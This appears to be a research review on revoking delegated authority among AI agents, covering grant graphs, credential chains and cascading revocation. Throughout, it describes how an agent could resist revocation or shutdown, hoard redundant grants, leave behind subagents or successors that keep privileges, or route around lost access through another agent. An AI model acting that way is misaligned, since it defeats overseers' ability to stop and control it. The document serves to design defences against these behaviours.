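Closing C's account is the only single act that ends access granted by both A and B. However, C also loses all its other privileges and stops working for B, who had no complaint. The remedy for the copied key is to replace B's key, which requires someone to know that C has it.

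### Seeking access and accumulating it

An agent might build up such access to protect its ability to finish its work. Soares and colleagues argued in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent pursuing almost any goal has a default incentive to resist being shut down or changed, since it would then achieve less of that goal. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' corrections despite this incentive. The argument extends to revocation, because an agent that loses access to the table can't finish the report it was told to write. Keeping a spare source of access therefore helps it finish the report, even if nobody gave it the aim of keeping access.

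Soares and colleagues also required that corrigible behaviour carry over to any subsystems the agent builds and to later versions of itself. Otherwise, an agent could accept its own shutdown but leave behind a subagent that does not accept one. D and E would be like such a subagent, because they keep the privilege after C's account has closed. None of the designs that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements.

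Successors raise the same difficulty in access control. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider agents that rewrite their own code and replace themselves with new versions. In their example, an agent that may spend up to 100 units and run as one copy produces two successors. A reviewer checks each successor separately, finds its changes harmless, and lets it inherit the grant. Together, the successors can spend up to 200 units and run as two copies. They could also do something together that nobody authorised, if one keeps the right to read sensitive data and the other keeps the right to send data outside.

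Zhu and Wang therefore require a successor to take over its predecessor's authority, or several successors to divide it. An old version restored from a backup counts as a new one, so it cannot reuse its earlier authorisation or recover a budget it has already spent. Evaluators must also be independent of the successor they approve, since a candidate could otherwise approve itself under several names.

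An agent can accumulate access even if it has no incentive to resist revocation. When a task fails for lack of a privilege, the agent asks someone for it, and when the task is done, nothing prompts the agent to give it back. After a year of such requests, each reasonable when made, several grantors may have given the agent privileges on the same table, although neither it nor anyone else intended this.

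The available studies of agent delegation mostly bear on accumulation. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) ran workflows in LangGraph, a framework for combining agents, and recorded which agent called which. In 13 of 25 combinations of workflow and input, at least one agent had more than one parent. The researchers chose the workflows, so this figure is weak evidence of how common multiple parents are elsewhere. They also extracted 47 graphs from 28 applications that other developers had written, and 31 contained a component with several parents. The graphs describe the flow of control, which is only a rough guide to who grants access to whom, but they make it likely that several sources of access arise from ordinary design.

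Of the same 47 graphs, 29 contained cycles. These are program loops and should not be counted as circular grants. A program can loop without anyone granting a privilege, for example when an agent retries a failed step.

In their paper on long-running agents, Zhu and Wang cite further evidence that access can persist even when nobody designed it to. Earlier tests of the stop controls in agent frameworks found tasks that continued after someone cancelled them or their time ran out.

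None of this shows an agent acting to keep its access or making circular grants. These studies were not designed to look for either behavior, so they leave open whether they have occurred.

The right remedy depends on why an agent's authority has become hard to revoke, and the grant graph does not show the reason. If the agent has merely accumulated access, its operators can tell it to list what it holds and return what it no longer needs. An agent that acts to protect its access may not cooperate. In their work on successors, Zhu and Wang assume an adversary that controls every version of the agent, including its code and its planning. They therefore keep the record of grants and the service that checks each action where the agent cannot alter them. This is the safer starting point, because controls outside the agent's reach also work on an agent that has only been careless.

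Even a cooperative agent may be unable to determine whether it is still authorised. Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of cases. Before the revocation, everyone held the same permissions in both cases. The revocation was also the same, but the agent kept its authority in only one case. Four openly available models received a short extract from the record of events, and each answered both cases correctly in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When they also received the authorisation system's decision, they got 15 or 16 pairs right.

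The extracts were limited to 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, and could omit the grant on which the answer depended, so the result is weak evidence about the models' reasoning. But it is good evidence that an agent should check the authorisation system before it acts, rather than rely on its own summary of what it may do.

### What the proposals for agent delegation allow

Whether an agent could hold authority in the ways described above depends on whether a grantee can receive the same privilege from two grantors, whether grants can form a circle, and which other grants a revocation also removes.

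Two papers from 2025 focus on whom an agent acts for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) defines *authenticated delegation* as a way for a website or other third party to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has permission for specific actions. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, also discusses agents that pass authority on repeatedly and agents that act for several users. According to Liu and colleagues, work of this kind only partly supports grantees with several parents and does not define exactly who loses authority when someone revokes one grant. The definitions in such work therefore don't determine what should happen to C when A revokes and B does not.

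#### Chains of credentials

Several working drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet standards body, make each delegation a link in a chain. These drafts have no official standing. In Hassan (2026), *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, each link may only narrow what the previous one allowed and may not extend its lifetime, and the service that receives a request checks every link. Another IETF draft, on agent attestation, lets agents delegate credentials to child agents, provided no credential outlives its parent. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving applications limited access to an account, but its existing rules for exchanging tokens don't define a verifiable chain of several delegations. IETF's *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026) adds a record of the chain.

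These chains behave like capability trees, where each credential has one parent, so an agent can have several parents only by holding several credentials. If D passes a credential back to C, that credential can't keep valid the one it was derived from.

The limit on lifetimes also prevents the members of a ring from extending one another's access indefinitely, even if nobody revokes anything. Suppose A gives C a credential that expires at 18:00. C can give D one that lasts until 18:00 at most, and D can't give C anything that lasts longer. Without the limit, C and D could keep renewing each other's access for another hour. In general, let *x*(*c*) be the expiry time of credential *c*, and suppose *x*(*c*) ≤ *x*(*p*) whenever *c* is issued under credential *p*. Then however often the members of a ring issue credentials to one another, none of those credentials can expire later than the last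 to expire of those they received from outside.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Once a credential expires, a service that receives it doesn't need to know whether anyone revoked it. The IETF working group on identity for programs that run across several systems has since adopted this draft and replaced it with its own version.

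With expiring credentials, the system decides at each renewal whether C keeps its access. If it renews C's credential automatically because C's account exists, C keeps its access even after A and B have revoked their grants. The system therefore has to trace the grants that support C's access at each renewal. Even then, revoked access can continue between renewals. If A revokes C's credential at 10:00, D's credential, which depends on C's, still works until 18:00 unless the receiving service checks whether the chain is intact.

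Sweeney's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) addresses that delay by combining existing mechanisms so that a revocation cascades in real time. It lists the lack of such a cascade among the gaps in current standards. This gap is harder to close when authority passes between organisations. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), which proposes no solution, finds that current mechanisms do not adequately constrain or verify authority that agents pass on across independently run organisations.

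#### Proposals with an explicit graph

Some of the research papers answer all three questions precisely enough to compare.

| Proposal | Can a grantee have two parents? | Can a ring form? | What a revocation reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | yes | no, by definition | every agent left without a path from a root |
| Choi and colleagues, without a limit on parents | yes | yes | every holder the owner no longer reaches |
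| Choi and colleagues, with one parent at most | no | no | everyone below the revoked grant |
| Zhu and Wang, on successors | no | no | every descendant that depends on the revoked authority |
| Zhu and Wang, on long-running agents | yes | yes, but without effect | all work that relies on the revoked root |

A root is a source of authority that depends on no other grant, like the owner in a grant graph. If C and D granted each other access in Zhu and Wang's scheme for long-running agents, the system would still record the same roots as sufficient, so these circular grants would add no support.

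Choi and colleagues allow each holder only one parent. This prevents rings because C already has a parent when D tries to grant the privilege back to C. If C loses that parent, the cascade removes D's authority before D can make the grant. For *N* holders and one privilege, the limit reduces what the system must store from order *N*² bits to order *N* log *N*. They also describe a variant in which grants stay on record after their grantor loses authority and take effect again if the grantor regains it, as orphaned grants do when a system postpones its search.

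In Zhu and Wang's scheme for successors, a descendant that was offline during the revocation loses its authority the next time it attempts a protected action. It can continue only if someone with independent authority gives it a new root. This is stricter than tracing, which would let C continue under B's existing grant.

Liu and colleagues used a rule equivalent to tracing and compared it with two simpler ones on recorded LangGraph workflows. One simpler rule revokes everyone below the withdrawn grant. The Agent Passport System, a proposal that allows each agent one parent, works this way. In 320 revocations where the grantee had another parent, this rule removed the grantee's authority every time and tracing never did. The other rule follows the graph only within the revoker's own organisation. It missed all 880 cases in which someone in another organisation should have lost authority.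 The results show that a system that treats a shared graph as a set of separate trees can revoke too much and too little at once, but they don't measure how often such failures happen in practice, because the workflows were the researchers' own.

A system can also go wrong when several people revoke at the same moment. Suppose A and B both revoke their grants to C, and the system works out the effect of each revocation on the original graph. Neither revocation removes anyone on its own, because C still has the other grant. If the system then combines the two results, C keeps access that no one supports. In 39,991 sampled sets of revocations on random graphs, this shortcut left access with someone who should have lost it in about 21% of cases. The system has to delete all the revoked grants first and then search once for who still has support.

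Liu and colleagues designed their scheme for agents spread across organisations, where there may be no one willing to show everyone the whole graph. Whoever announces a revocation provides a proof instead. For each agent that keeps its authority, the proof includes a path of unrevoked grants from a root. For each agent that loses it, the proof lists every grant to that agent and shows that the unrevoked ones all come from other agents that lose authority. Each agent's organisation signs the list of grants the agent has accepted, so that nobody can leave one out.

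Although their model excludes rings, this proof would handle one correctly. If C and D hold the privilege only from each other, both belong in the group that loses it, and neither has an unrevoked grant from outside that group. A path from a root would need such a grant to enter the group, so no path exists. Dropping the ban on rings would therefore not weaken the check.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, is less specific about the graph but covers more of an agent's operation. An agent that delegates a task may pass on only the permissions the task needs. Separate "meta-permissions" determine which permissions it may grant, because an agent that can use a tool safely may be a poor judge of whether another agent can. If an agent's reputation falls suddenly or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour, the system invalidates active tokens along the whole delegation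 chain. The framework's account of permissions does not specify what happens to a subagent that also holds a token through another chain, so a system builder would have to choose between the rules above.

### Authority the graph does not record

Tracing correctly identifies which recorded grants survive a revocation. It doesn't affect B's independent grant to C, and it can't find authority that an agent received by other means.

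Griffiths and Wade already excluded stolen identities and copied data, and once the system had checked a permission, they let it remain valid until the end of the transaction. This delay mattered little in a database, where most transactions are short. But an agent's task can run for days, and if the system checks C's authority only at the start, a revocation may take days to have any effect.

An agent's work can also continue outside the agent. In an example from Zhu and Wang, an agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its controller then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that the program has stopped. All three steps succeed, but the queue has already accepted the message, and another worker can still use it to complete the reservation. The token may also have been used to create other credentials, which remain valid after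 it is revoked.

Zhu and Wang make each service that carries out protected actions refuse new requests under the revoked authority. The services also account for every message in transit between them, because a message could otherwise leave one service just before a check and reach the next just after it. In their tests, work that an agent had already scheduled still went through in two runs where the controller only cancelled the task, and in one where it only revoked the authority at the root. With this barrier at the service, the work failed in both runs. It also failed after a restart and when an outdated process attempted it.

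Their system reports a revocation as complete only if it has evidence from every service involved. If a service doesn't answer or can't show what it has accepted, the system reports the result as "indeterminate", however long the controller waits. This is inconvenient for an administrator who wants a definite answer, but it is better than assuming the revocation succeeded when a service hasn't answered.

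Preventing copies of credentials is easier than finding them afterwards. Kasselman and colleagues advise against static access keys, which usually last a long time and work for anyone who has them. They recommend binding each credential to a secret key, so that a copy is useless without the key. They also forbid letting the language model see credentials. The surrounding program attaches them to each request, so malicious text can't trick the model into revealing them. These measures don't help if the agent can run arbitrary commands on the machine where its keys are stored, unless special hardware protects the keys.

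An agent may not need a credential to get data. After C has lost its access, it can ask D, which still has access from someone else, to read the table and send back the contents. The grant graph still correctly shows that C has no privilege. To prevent C from getting the data, the system would have to control what D may do with the data it reads, which a grant graph doesn't describe. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns of a related danger, the "confused deputy", in which an outsider tricks an agent with valid credentials into misusing them.

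A different error arises when one agent controls two accounts, because the graph treats them as two holders. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which helps an administrator find all the grants an agent has received. But a subagent counts as a separate agent and has its own identifier. If C has its subagent D ask B for access, B may believe that D is unrelated to C and grant D what it would have refused C. The administrator therefore needs a record of who started each agent as well as who granted it what.

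### When a second source is worth having

The same redundancy that makes an agent hard to stop can keep useful work going. Suppose C is halfway through moving customer records to a new database when A, tidying up old permissions, revokes the wrong grant. C stops and leaves the records split between two places, unless B has also authorised C. B's authorisation would also keep the move going if A left the company and someone closed A's account without asking what depended on it.

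*Intelligent AI Delegation* makes a broader version of this argument. It warns that a network of agents designed only for efficiency, without enough redundancy, becomes brittle. A single agent that coordinates all the others is also a single point of failure. The paper is mainly concerned with keeping other agents available to do the work, which doesn't require any one agent to have several sources of authority. A spare agent with its own grant could take over from C without making C any harder to stop.

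For many tasks, the case for a second source is also weaker for agents than for people. An agent that loses access halfway through a report can wait until someone restores it, and the delay does little harm. The case is strong where an interruption does damage that is hard to reverse, as with the half-moved records. Even there, a second source protects only against a grantor's mistake or absence. If the agent is at fault, B's grant lets it continue doing harm after A has noticed and revoked.

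It therefore matters who chooses the second source. If A and B both decide that the migration should survive the loss of either of them, they have accepted that both must act to stop it, but nobody has accepted this if C collects the grants on its own initiative. When C asks B for access, the system can tell B that C already has it from A. The system can also withhold the grant option from agents that don't need to delegate, and require the owner's approval before an agent with the option grants anything back to an agent above it.

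Zhu and Wang propose a useful compromise that lets C continue its work for A after A's revocation, but only once the system has recorded that the work now relies on B's authority alone. Their scheme does not require B's consent. An organisation could add that requirement for sensitive work, because B may have authorised C for a different job and may not know that A has just revoked its grant. For the half-finished migration, B might agree to let C complete the move and nothing else.

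The owner still needs a way to stop C at once, no matter who authorised it. Closing C's account does this only if the system then traces grants from the owner, so that D and E also lose their access, and outside services refuse the work C has already queued with them.
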